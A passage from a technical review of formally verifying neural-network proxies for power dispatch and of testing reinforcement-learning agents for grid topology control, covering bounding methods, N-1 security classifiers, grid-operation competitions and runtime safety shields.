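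For live dispatch, a proxy backed by a check and a solver is as secure as the solver alone if the check covers every limit and contingency. But it takes longer than average when the proxy's dispatch fails the check and the solver has to run. This is most likely in unusual conditions, such as a storm that has already taken out several lines, when operators may most need a quick answer. Operators therefore have to leave enough time for the full solution at every dispatch. To do without the backup, they would need proof before putting the proxy into service that its dispatch is safe for every input in a stated range.

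## What can be proved about a neural network before it dispatches power?

Neural network verification can prove, before an operator uses a network, that its dispatches will stay within limits. It computes a bound on the network's output that provably holds for every input in a given range, called the input domain. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula that a program can analyse.

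### A network small enough to check by hand

In the first three-bus grid, let the demand at C, *D*, be between 80 and 95 MW. As before, the generator at B must produce at least 2*D* − 150 MW to protect the direct line from A to C, and at most 150 − *D* MW to protect the line from B to C. Suppose that training has produced a network with two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,D-85),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,85-D),\qquad p_B=25+2h_1-h_2$$

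The step max(0, *z*) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. This network assigns B 20 MW when demand is 80 MW and 45 MW when demand is 95 MW, and both outputs are within the limits. To cover the demands in between, the verifier looks for the demand that makes the following margin smallest:

$$m=p_B-(2D-150)$$

If *m* is never negative, the direct line never overloads.

The exact method rewrites each ReLU as a choice between two cases. If *z* always lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then *h* = max(0, *z*) is equivalent to

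$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le u\,b,\quad h\le z-l\,(1-b),\quad b\in\{0,1\}$$

Setting *b* to 1 forces *h* to equal *z*, and setting it to 0 forces *h* to be zero. For the first neuron, *l* is −5 and *u* is 10. The whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities with one yes-or-no variable per neuron, which commercial solvers can handle. Here the smallest margin is 5 MW, at every demand from 85 to 95 MW, so the line is safe. If the smallest margin were negative, the solver would return a demand that causes an overload, and an engineer could confirm the overload in simulation.

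Proving properties of a neural network is difficult because each extra neuron doubles the number of possible on-off patterns. Solvers rule out most patterns without trying them, but *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Bounds that are quick but loose

A method that needs less computation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. When demand is between 80 and 95 MW, *h*₁ is between 0 and 10 and *h*₂ is between 0 and 5, so B's output is between 20 and 45 MW. The upper limit on B, 150 − *D*, is never below 55 MW, which proves that the line from B to C is safe.

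It is harder to prove that B's output stays above its lower limit. The limit can be as high as 40 MW and the output as low as 20 MW, so the interval bound on the margin is −20 MW. The true minimum is +5 MW. The interval bound is 25 MW too low because it pairs the output at the lowest demand with the limit at the highest demand.

Straight-line bounds avoid most of this error because they keep track of how each quantity depends on *D*. The best-known family of these methods is CROWN. Any line *a*(*D* − 85), with *a* between 0 and 1, lies on or below *h*₁. Over this range of demand, the line (95 − *D*)/3 lies on or above *h*₂. Substituting both gives

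$$m\ \ge\ 25+2a\,(D-85)-\frac{95-D}{3}-(2D-150)$$

With *a* = 1, the right-hand side is (*D* − 80)/3, which is never negative, so the direct line is safe, though with zero margin at *D* = 80. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slope to improve the bound. With *a* = 5/6, the right-hand side is 1.67 MW at every demand.

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap. If the verifier splits the range at 85 MW, each neuron is either on or off throughout each half, so the network's output is a straight line in each and the bound is the exact 5 MW. On a larger network, the verifier splits only where the bound is too loose to settle the question. The program α,β-CROWN does this for many branches at once on a graphics processor.

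Li and colleagues call a verifier complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Mixed-integer programming and full branch and bound are complete. Methods that use only interval or straight-line bounds are incomplete, because a negative bound may mean that the network breaks a limit or only that the bound is loose.

### Classifiers for N-1 security

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) introduced these methods to power systems. Its neural networks classified a proposed dispatch as safe or unsafe, rather than choosing one, so that operators could screen many cases quickly. With the mixed-integer encoding, the verifier computed how far the inputs could move from a given operating point before the classification changed.

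The first test used the DC approximation on a 9-bus grid with three generators and a wind farm, and covered six line outages. The network had three layers of 50 neurons. In a second version, the smallest 80% of the weights were set to zero and the network was retrained. Accuracy on unseen cases fell from 98.3% to 97.8%, but one proof took 2.1 seconds instead of 473, mainly because the solver's problem had fewer yes-or-no variables.

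One network, with four layers of 100 neurons, classified dispatches as safe or unsafe on a 162-bus grid with 24 line outages. The solver had no answer after 50 minutes with all the network's weights in place, but it finished in 22 seconds with 80% of them removed. It proved that the sparse network classifies every dispatch as unsafe if each generator and wind farm runs below 65.2% of its range. The correct threshold was 66.2%.

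These proofs establish how the classifier will label a dispatch, but the label can be wrong. On the 9-bus grid, the region that the sparse network provably classifies as safe was slightly larger than the region that really is safe, so it included some dispatches that would overload a line after an outage. The misclassified cases that the verifier finds can be used for retraining. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 of them to the training data, accuracy on unseen cases rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

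The 14-bus test used the AC model and also required that small oscillations die out. Only 15 of the 1,500 test cases were safe, so a program that classified everything as unsafe would be 99.0% accurate. The neural network was 99.8% accurate. It recognised 12 of the 15 safe cases and never made the more dangerous mistake of classifying an unsafe case as safe. It was over a thousand times faster than the conventional calculation.

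The last test used the 162-bus system again, this time with the AC model, five line outages, and uncertain wind and demand. Accuracy was 90.5%. The network classified 3,757 cases as safe, but 609 of these, about one in six, were unsafe. For 31.6% of the test cases, the verifier found that changing the inputs by at most 1% could produce a wrong classification. A screening tool with this error rate would need a conventional check of every case it classified as safe.

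### Generator limits on a 300-bus grid

A network that chooses the dispatch has to satisfy hundreds of limits at once. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, combined them into a single question. The smaller of two numbers is

$$\min(x,y)=x-\max(0,\,x-y)$$

which is itself a ReLU calculation. A few extra layers at the end of the network can therefore compute the smallest margin over all the limits, and the verifier only has to bound that one number.

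Chevalier and colleagues tested a network with 1,000 ReLUs on a 300-bus grid under the DC approximation. They checked whether its dispatch could exceed the upper limit of any of 68 generators when each load varied independently by up to 25% either way. The network failed at the true limits, and the proof succeeded only after they raised every limit by 20%. With the raised limits, the verifier α,β-CROWN took 18 seconds, while Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had not finished after an hour.

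The N-1 test in the same paper used only four buses, four lines and a network with four ReLUs. The network was trained on loads of up to 2 pu but verified only up to 0.1 pu. Gurobi proved the dispatch secure for every line limit tested. Chevalier and colleagues' own method, without branching, did so only in the two cases with the loosest limits.

### AC optimal power flow on up to 793 buses

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) verified neural networks for much larger grids, using the AC model. It compared two kinds of neural network. A power network returns each generator's output and voltage setting, and a conventional power flow program then calculates the voltages and flows everywhere else. Because that program works by repeated correction, bounds cannot be propagated through it, and the proofs cover only the generators. A voltage network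 returns the voltage at every bus. All other quantities follow from fixed formulas, so the verifier can bound every line current, voltage and generator output.

The main innovation was to include a proven bound on violations in training. Ordinary training penalises violations in the sampled cases. Giraud and colleagues also used CROWN to compute an upper bound on the violation over the whole input domain, and trained the network to reduce that bound along with the prediction error. The penalties on voltage and current began after 50 of the 1,000 training rounds, and those on generators after 300. Tighter bounds on voltage and current also tighten the bounds on power, which is their product. Halfway through training, the program set half the weights to zero.

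During training, simple formulas replaced the harder parts of the AC equations. For example, the verifier sees each voltage as two components, *a* and *b*, and its magnitude is √(*a*² + *b*²). The program used an upper bound,

$$\max(|a|,|b|)+0.414\,\min(|a|,|b|)$$

which is at most about 8% too high. For components of 0.8 and 0.6, the true magnitude is 1.0 and the bound is 1.05. An error of that size would use up the whole permitted voltage range, so the final verification applied α,β-CROWN to the exact equations.

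The verifier could answer only yes-or-no questions, such as whether any voltage can exceed its limit by more than 0.2 pu. A binary search turned the answers into a ceiling by halving the range of possible values each time. If the verifier ran out of time on a question, the search treated safety as unproved, so the final ceiling is valid but may be too high. The time limit for each ceiling was 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones.

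Each load could be anywhere between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. On the 793-bus grid, the proven upper bound on voltage violations fell from 53.0 pu with ordinary training to 0.35 pu with the new method. The bound on line current violations fell from 38.3 to 2.1 pu, and the bound on generator output violations fell from 3,820 to 4.7 pu. Training took 28 hours instead of 20, but the dispatches still cost close to the optimum.

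A ceiling of 0.35 pu on voltage violations is far too high for operating a grid, because it would allow a voltage of 0.60 pu where the minimum is 0.95 pu. The problem also included no contingencies, so even a ceiling of zero would have shown only that the intact grid stays within its limits.

### Loose bounds and real violations

A ceiling of 53 pu means that the bound was extremely loose, not that the voltage could reach 53 times its normal value. The largest violation in Giraud and colleagues' 5,000 test cases gives a lower limit, because the true worst case must be at least that bad. The table shows both limits for the voltage networks trained with the new method. Each cell gives the worst test case followed by the proven ceiling, both in per unit.

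| Grid | Voltage violation | Line current violation | Generator output violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 to 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.30 to 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.61 | 1.48 to 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 0.08 to 0.37 | 0.36 to 0.71 | 3.70 to 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.08 to 2.12 | 0.76 to 4.66 |

Only one of the twelve cells is a proof of safety, showing that no line on the 57-bus grid can exceed its limit for any combination of loads in the range. In ten of the other eleven, the tests alone had already found a violation. The generator violations are large. At the usual scale of 100 MW per unit, the 300-bus network assigned some generator an output at least 370 MW outside its limits.

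Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can clamp a generator's set point to its limit but can't do the same to voltages and line flows, which follow from physics. But if clamping cuts one generator's output by 370 MW, other generators have to make up the difference, and the line flows are no longer the ones in the proof.

It is unclear how much the new training reduced real violations. The ceilings fell by large factors, but the worst test cases hardly changed. On the 793-bus grid, the largest voltage violation in the tests rose from 0.01 to 0.05 pu while the ceiling fell from 53.0 to 0.35. Giraud and colleagues conclude that the network learned the AC equations more precisely, but the test results suggest that much of the improvement came instead from making the network easier to bound. That is still valuable, because a verifier cannot use a network that nobody can bound.

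Giraud and colleagues generated the test demands so that loads mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.75, while the proofs cover every combination of loads, including one town at 60% of nominal and its neighbour at 100%. This widens the gap between the test results and the proved ceilings, because some of the worst cases may be combinations that rarely occur.

The other is the AC equations. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range of loads towards a single value, the ceilings for the networks that predict power fell almost to zero, but those for the networks that predict voltage stayed high. Running a network once gives the exact answer for a single set of loads, so a high ceiling on a very narrow range points to loose bounds, or to a violation that one run would reveal. Lines with very low reactance make the problem worse. For a line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, an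 error of 0.01 pu in a predicted voltage becomes an error of about 50 pu in the current.

A better search for real violations would narrow the gap from below. Li and colleagues' method searches by solving a version of the problem that represents every ReLU exactly, so each solution is a real input to the network paired with its true output. The method alternates this search with β-CROWN's proven bounds and stops when the two are close enough. So far it has been tested on image classifiers, not on grids.

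### Certified bounds for security-constrained dispatch

*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) applies the interval method directly to the security problem, with no neural network. It considers a market where both generation and demand are flexible, and the aim is to maximise surplus, which is the value of power to customers minus generation costs and penalties for power imbalances and overloads. This calculation can be written as a chain of sums and ReLU-like steps, so verification software can process it as if it were a neural network.

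Under the DC approximation, the flow on each line after an outage is a linear function of the dispatch. Tekeler and colleagues precomputed these functions for every contingency. Their largest case had 8,316 buses, 11,972 lines and 6,289 contingencies, or about 75 million post-outage flows. Bounding the surplus took an average of 23.8 seconds per time period. On grids of up to 617 buses, where Gurobi could find the optimum, the average gap between the bound and the optimum was below 4% for every grid size, and the largest gap was 22.6%.

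The method gives an upper bound on the surplus of any dispatch in the permitted range. If the bound is negative, no permitted dispatch has a positive surplus, and the operator can skip the full calculation. The bound was negative in all 25 cases on a 2,000-bus grid. But the method does not return a dispatch or show that any particular one is secure.

The small average gap also needs careful interpretation because interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. Its best case can therefore combine maximum demand with minimum generation, which no grid can do. The ceiling may come close to the true optimum mainly because, in these test cases, power is worth far more to customers than it costs to produce.

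### Proofs of near-optimality

A verifier can also bound how much money a proxy wastes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, looked for the demand at which a proxy's dispatch costs the most above the optimum. This seems to need one optimisation inside another, because the optimum is itself the answer to a problem that changes with demand. They showed that it doesn't. If *x* is the demand, *ŷ*(*x*) the proxy's dispatch and *y* any dispatch allowed at that demand, the verifier can solve

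$$\max_{x,\,y}\ \big[c(x,\hat y(x))-c(x,y)\big]$$

The solver wants the difference to be as large as possible, so it will choose the cheapest *y* without being told to.

Chen and colleagues scaled total demand up and down by a chosen percentage and let each load vary by a further 5%. They used DC proxies with a repair step that guarantees power balance and generator limits. On a 300-bus grid, the solver took about seven minutes when total demand could vary by 2% and nearly three hours when it could vary by 5%. It did not finish within six hours at 10% or 20%, or at any tested percentage on a 1,354-bus grid.

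When the solver runs out of time, the largest excess cost it has found can understate the worst case. On the 300-bus grid, it proved that the worst excess cost at 5% was about $651,000, but the largest it had found at 10% when time ran out was $597,000. The 10% range contains the 5% range, so the true worst case at 10% is at least $651,000. On the 1,354-bus grid at 20%, the largest excess found was $579,000 and the proven upper limit was $236 million, about 400 times as high.

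Klamkin and colleagues argue against screening proxies in this way, because verification takes a lot of computation and judging a proxy by its rare worst cases is too pessimistic. They prefer the certificate described earlier, which checks each dispatch as the proxy produces it. Their argument is convincing for cost, since a solver can replace the rare expensive dispatch. It is weaker for security limits if there is no time to run a solver, because a single bad dispatch could then cause a blackout.

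### How much load could a network disconnect?

Some decisions made by neural networks can cut off customers directly. In dry, windy weather, grid companies sometimes switch off lines that might start a wildfire. Choosing lines to minimize both fire risk and the number of customers disconnected takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, even with a convex relaxation of the AC equations. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to choose the lines instead and asked how much load the networks' choices could shed.

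They treated this as a contest between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses the loads and fire risks that the network receives as input, and the network switches off lines in response. The defender then adjusts the generators to keep as many customers connected as possible. The attacker's search is only local and may miss worse cases, so the result is a lower bound on the worst-case damage, whereas Giraud and colleagues computed upper bounds.

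The search took between one and about 30 seconds for neural networks with up to 9.6 million weights. On the 118-bus grid, it found a case with 39.1 pu of load shed, while the worst of 100 random samples shed 27.2 pu. At the usual 100 MW per pu, 39.1 pu is about 3,900 MW, on a grid with a nominal load of 4,242 MW. On a 24-bus grid, for a neural network with layers of the same size, the search found a case with 20.8 pu of load shed and the worst random sample shed 6.8 pu, so random testing can evidently miss most of the possible load shed.

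These figures do not show that the network made a mistake. Its instructions include a weight for fire risk, and an exact solver given the same inputs might also have disconnected many customers. The paper does not make that comparison, so an operator cannot tell how much of the damage was due to the network and how much to the policy it was trained to follow.

### What does a successful proof cover?

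Giraud and colleagues' 57-bus result shows how specific a proof is. It applies to one neural network with one set of trained weights, and to the 57-bus AC model with every line in service and every reactance exactly as in the database. Each load's real and reactive demand must lie between 60% and 100% of nominal. Under those conditions, the voltages the neural network returns imply a current within the limit on every line.

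Retraining the network invalidates the proof, even if the new version scores better in tests. So does a change to the grid, such as a line out for maintenance. The proof also doesn't cover inputs outside its domain, such as demand at 105% of nominal or a cold morning when only one of the 42 loads exceeds its range. The control software can easily check for such inputs before using the network by comparing 84 numbers with their limits, and call a conventional solver if any is out of range. This check relies on correct measurements and cannot detect the modelling errors discussed earlier.

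The voltages that the neural network returns do not match the actual demand exactly. On the 57-bus grid, the loads they imply differed from the actual loads by an average of about 2% for real power and 4% for reactive power. On the 793-bus grid, the differences were 15% and 28%. When an operator applies the dispatch, the grid settles into a slightly different state, which the proof does not cover. A neural network that returns power instead of voltages avoids this problem because a power flow program balances every bus, but then the proof does not cover the lines. Giraud and colleagues propose to close this gap by computing a guaranteed range around the power flow solution.

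Every proof also depends on the verifier being correct. α,β-CROWN is a large numerical program, and a bug or rounding error in it could produce a false proof. Proof assistants such as Lean offer stronger assurance because a small trusted program, the kernel, rechecks every step of a proof. AI systems can now write such proofs. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes an AI pipeline that produced 7,384 lines of Lean to prove how fast an optimisation method converges. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) provides an open-source library of control theory, including stability results, intended for verifying physical systems run by software.

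Neither work deals with electricity grids, and no AI-written, machine-checked proof for power-system software appears to have been published. A method like Loop-OPF would be a natural first candidate because its guarantee rests on a convergence theorem. A proof about a specific trained network would be harder, since the proof assistant would have to check the bounds for every branch that the verifier explored.

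Each of these proofs covers a single decision. A controller that acts repeatedly, with each action affecting the next measurement, needs a different kind of proof.

For dispatch, the largest omission is N-1 security. Under the AC model, a voltage network predicts only the state of the intact grid. An outage changes the voltages even though the dispatch stays the same, and finding the new voltages requires the power flow calculation that bound propagation cannot handle. The DC approximation is more promising because Tekeler and colleagues already compute the flows after thousands of outages in a form that verification software accepts. In principle, someone could attach that calculation to the output of a dispatch network and verify the two together. The bounds might be too loose to prove anything on a large grid, and the only N-1 verification of a dispatch network described here used a four-bus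 grid.

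## Can learned agents keep a grid running through line outages and overloads?

When a line fails, operators may have only minutes to relieve the resulting overloads, and each action affects which actions they can take next. Reinforcement learning agents suit this problem because they learn to choose sequences of actions. Researchers have tested them mostly on topology control, which relieves overloads by switching lines or regrouping connections in a substation.

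Topology control is cheap because it uses circuit breakers that grids already have, which can often survive tens of thousands of operations, whereas changing generation or demand usually means paying someone (Han, Xu and Hill, *Power Grid Topology Control*, 2026).

### Why the problem is hard

The second three-bus grid shows how switching works. Suppose that bus 1 supplies all 150 MW to bus 3, and that hot weather cuts the rating of line 1–2 from 80 to 40 MW. That line carries 50 MW, or 125% of its rating. If the operator disconnects it, all 150 MW flows over line 1–3, which then runs at 94% of its 160 MW rating. The overload disappears without any change in generation. But losing line 1–3 would now black out bus 3, because the generator at bus 2 is idle. (The grid was not secure before the switch either, since the same outage would have put 150 MW on a line rated for 40.)

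Operators can also split a substation, whose lines, generators and loads connect to shared conductors called busbars. Separating two busbars and dividing the connections between them turns the substation into two buses and changes the paths power takes. With *d* connections there are 2ᵈ ways to divide them, or 2ᵈ⁻¹ if swapping the two busbars counts as the same split. Twelve connections give 2,048 options, and two such substations together give over four million. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) lists 73,357 actions for a 118-bus test grid, before combining any of them.

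An agent typically acts every five minutes. It observes the flow on each line, the generation and demand at each bus, which lines are out of service, and how long it must wait before using each device again. It also has to act before overloads spread. In the simulator Grid2Op, the default settings in Grid2Op's *Parameters* disconnect a line after two steps above its limit, or at once if the flow exceeds a higher threshold. The line then stays out for ten steps. Under the DC approximation, when line *e* trips, the flow on another line ℓ becomes

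$$f_\ell' = f_\ell + L_{\ell e}\,f_e$$

where *L* is the share of the lost flow that moves to line ℓ. If a line carrying 120 MW trips and 40% of its flow moves to a line that carries 70 MW and is rated at 100, the second line carries 118 MW and its own countdown begins. A few such steps can black out the grid.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The French transmission operator RTE has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019. Editions since 2020 have used RTE's Grid2Op simulator. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest 2020 edition. Each test scenario covered a simulated week in 2,016 steps. Lines went out for maintenance, and on one of the two tracks a program called the opponent also disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. A run ended as soon as any customer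 lost supply.

An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that does nothing, and 80 for completing the week. The last 20 points were for reducing operating costs, and no agent earned any of them.

The team that won the 2019 competition, on a 14-bus grid, first trained a neural network to imitate examples and then used deep Q-learning, in which the network estimates the long-term reward of each action (*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022)). A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks of the large 2020 competition. It cut the list of actions to 1,000 and improved its neural network partly by an evolutionary method, which varies the weights at random and keeps the best versions. It scored 59 on the track with an opponent, compared with about 25 for a baseline built from expert rules. In nine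 of that track's 24 test weeks, no agent reached the end of the week.

The top ten teams on each track all simulated actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues note that even the reinforcement learning teams did not fully trust their neural networks' decisions. The runner-up on the track without an opponent used no learning and instead simulated 200 well-chosen actions. In 2021 the organisers also scored agents on warning a human operator before a failure, and the two best completed 16 of 24 scenarios (*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021)).

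### A 2026 entry without a learned rule

In the 2026 edition, one of the five top-ranked entries had no learned decision rule. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a grid with 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators. When the forecast shows a serious overload, the controller collects candidate actions from a library of substation layouts that have worked in simulation, a short list of line openings, and an optimisation program that adjusts generators and storage. It uses the AC model to simulate ten minutes of grid operation under each candidate, then picks the one with the lowest combined score for overloads, wasted renewable energy and generator changes.

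The controller completed 189 of the 208 final test weeks, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. It also completed 706 of 764 practice runs, while a do-nothing baseline completed 152.

Earlier versions included learned components, but none clearly helped. A network that proposed extra actions made no detectable difference, and the best network for ranking actions only matched the hand-written formula. A network that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. Krame Kadurha and colleagues limit this conclusion to the models they tried.

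The completion figures overstate how well the controller copes with surprise outages. Under the competition's rules, the opponent cannot attack a region if one of the attackable lines there is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each of the three regions whenever loading permits. Over the 764 practice runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62, so most runs had no surprise outage. Without this tactic, the controller still completed 679 runs, which is better evidence of robustness. On a real grid, disconnecting these lines would not prevent storm outages and would leave fewer alternative paths for power.

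### Tree search in the style of AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the program with which DeepMind mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. On a grid, the search simulates an action, then actions that could follow it, and spends most of its time on promising branches. From state *s*, it next explores the action *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

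*Q* is the average reward found so far after that action, *P* is the probability that the neural network assigns to it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant *c* sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried actions.

An agent of this type won the 2022 competition. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested which parts of the method matter, using the 14-bus grid and 28-day episodes of 8,064 steps.

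| Agent | Average share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) with switching actions | 40.3% |
| Best PPO version, with added heuristics | 91.8% |
| Tree search, original reward | 92.8% |
| Tree search, one point for each step survived | 98.4% |

The last three figures are the best results reached during training, averaged over four runs, so they may flatter the methods slightly.

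The tree search depended on choices made by hand. It ran only when a line reached 98% of its limit, and it left out mirror-image actions, which cut the list from 405 to 203. Agents given only line loadings learned faster and more steadily than agents given every observation. The neural network added surprisingly little, as the search survived 7,250 steps with its guidance and 7,220 without it. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not sufficient, and that performance may come more from the search and the physical rules than from the learned policy.

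The method also needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the best PPO version. It is unclear how well it would scale from 203 actions to tens of thousands.

### A learned estimate of overload risk

Dogoulis and Cordy address the size of the action list directly. They trained a neural network to predict the highest line loading one step after any given action. When the grid is under stress, their agent keeps the actions with the lowest predicted loading, which on the 118-bus grid means 512 out of 73,357. A second network, the policy, gives each of these a score, ℓ(*a*), which the agent adjusts for risk:

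$$\tilde\ell(a)=\ell(a)-\frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\widehat{\text{Risk}}(a)$$

The constants β and τ set how strongly the predicted loading counts against an action. The agent then picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked.

The agent kept the 14-bus grid running for the full week in every test, as did a program that simulated every available action. On a 36-substation grid, the agent kept power running for an average of 1,774 of 2,017 steps, compared with 1,391 for PPO. The agent took 0.9 milliseconds per step, while simulating every action took 184 milliseconds.

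The 118-bus grid, which also had an opponent, was much harder. The risk-informed agent lasted 435 steps, or about 36 hours, while PPO lasted about 9 hours. LJN, a specialised agent adapted from a winning entry in a 2023 competition, lasted about 60 hours but took 2.5 times as long per decision. Part of the gap with LJN arises because the risk-informed agent could make only one switching action at a time, although the rules allowed up to three line and three substation changes. The averages are also uncertain because they come from only five test weeks.

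Neither agent came close to surviving an average week. Both used only switching. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues also adjusted generators and storage, and it completed 92% of its practice runs on a similar 118-bus grid. The test scenarios differ, but the gap suggests that switching alone is not enough on a heavily stressed grid.

### How a one-step shield works and fails

A shield checks each action that a policy proposes and blocks any that look unsafe. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik trained policies on a 14-bus grid with a short list of actions: do nothing, or disconnect one line. The shield simulates the proposed action, *ã*, one step ahead and computes the predicted loading of every line, ρ̂, as a fraction of its limit. The action that reaches the grid is

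$$a=\begin{cases}\tilde a & \text{if } \max_\ell \hat\rho_\ell(\tilde a)\le 0.98\\ \text{do nothing} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text instead describes a limit of 100% and a search for a similar but safe action.

Malik tested the shield by forcing a line out of service in episodes of 200 steps, or just under 17 hours.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Actions blocked per episode |
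|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 50 | 121% | – |
| Plain policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped the plain policy survive about three times as long. Malik describes safety under the shield as a "runtime invariant", meaning that it always holds, but peak loading averaged 114%, so it did not always hold. The two-level policy, which selects from abstract switching goals, did much better but hardly ever triggered the shield, so its result is little evidence of what the shield can do.

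One weakness is that the shield never checks whether doing nothing is safe. Suppose an outage leaves a line at 120% of its limit, and the policy proposes a switch that would bring every line down to 99% or less. The shield blocks the switch because 99% is above its 98% threshold, so the line stays at 120% and trips two steps later. The shield could avoid this mistake if it compared the proposed action with doing nothing, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller does.

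A one-step look-ahead is also too short, because an overloaded line usually trips later than that. An action might leave a line at 97% of its limit and pass the check, but if the flow rises by 1% per step, the line will exceed its limit within four steps. By then a waiting period may prevent the agent from reversing the switch. Krame Kadurha and colleagues added a check that looks eight steps ahead when a line is already overloaded, and removing it cut completed runs from 706 to 688.

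The third problem would appear only outside the simulator. The shield predicts outcomes with the same simulator that then produces them, so both use the same line data and load model. On a real grid, the two-percentage-point gap between the threshold and the limit would have to cover every modelling error. In the first three-bus example, errors of up to 5% in the reactances could raise the flow on a line by about 3%, which is more than that gap can absorb.

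### Survival is not N-1 security

Even a perfect one-step prediction would not make the grid N-1 secure, because the shield does not simulate further outages. In the three-bus grid, it would allow line 1–2 to be disconnected because the remaining line would run at 94% of its limit, even though one more outage would then black out bus 3.

The experiments on learned agents described here report survival, reward or loading, but none reports whether the grid stayed N-1 secure. A grid can survive the outages that occur in a test without being N-1 secure, which requires it to be able to withstand any single outage on the list at every moment. In the 2026 competition, for example, the opponent could attack only 22 of the 186 lines. Zetto and colleagues use the term "N-1", but for a method of shortening the action list to 82 actions.

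Some agents also treat the ordinary limits as costs. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) train an agent to keep down the share of buses outside their voltage limits and the share of overloaded lines. A large language model suggests better actions for the unsafe examples in the training data, and a simulator checks these suggestions before the agent learns from them. This method reduced violations on 36-bus and 118-bus grids but did not rule them out.

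Testing for N-1 security would not be difficult. Grid2Op's documentation includes an example that applies an action in a simulated copy of the grid, disconnects a line and checks for overloads. Testing 512 candidate actions against the loss of each of 186 lines requires about 95,000 power flow calculations. The linear model that Titz and colleagues ran on a graphics processor could do these in about a tenth of a second, which would leave plenty of time for an AC check of the chosen action.

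Conventional optimisation already plans switching this way. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) used data from TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, for one heavily congested day. They calculated the worst line loading after any single outage for 252,094 possible topologies. With no switching, this loading peaked at 144%. An exact search found a plan with five topology changes that kept it to about 80% all day. The search took less than three minutes once the power flows had been calculated. In 30 minutes, an evolutionary algorithm found no plan that kept the loading below 100%.

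Learned methods could fail in the same way as this heuristic, by producing plausible plans but missing the secure ones. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest training an agent to imitate the exact plans. Their result assumes perfect forecasts and uses the DC approximation, and they caution that it does not certify voltages or stability.

### Has any agent transferred to a real grid?

The evidence on whether agents transfer between grids comes from simulation. Malik ran his controllers, without retraining, on a grid from the 2021 competition. He says it has 118 buses, but *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) lists 36 substations and 59 lines. The two-level policy with a safety filter and the plain policy without one both survived all 200 steps, with average peak loadings of 87% and 88%, so the test was too easy to show that the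 filter or the two-level design helped. Malik also doesn't explain how a neural network built for 20 lines could take inputs from a grid with 59 or control it.

No experiment described here put a learned agent in control of a real grid. Switching on a real grid also has to meet requirements that the competitions leave out. In *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026) list several that optimisation software cannot yet include directly, such as short-circuit currents, stability, the order in which breakers operate and the procedure for restoring the grid after a blackout. On a test grid modelled on Germany's, their optimiser cut its objective, which is mainly the cost of relieving congestion, by 47%. But its solution required 76 switching actions in 12 hours, which they did not expect operators to accept. Keeping one topology for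 the last seven hours raised the objective by no more than 0.5%.

The competitions usually compare agents with a baseline that does nothing, which is also easier to beat than real grid operators. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* applied a conventional optimiser to real planning data and found that switching could reduce the optimiser's objective by up to 50.7%. German operators' switching plans for the next day already achieved about 70% of that reduction.

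## Can a learned controller of voltage and frequency be proved stable?

A dispatch can satisfy every line and voltage limit, before and after an outage, and still lead to a blackout. A disturbance may push the generators so far that they never reach the steady state that a power flow program calculates.

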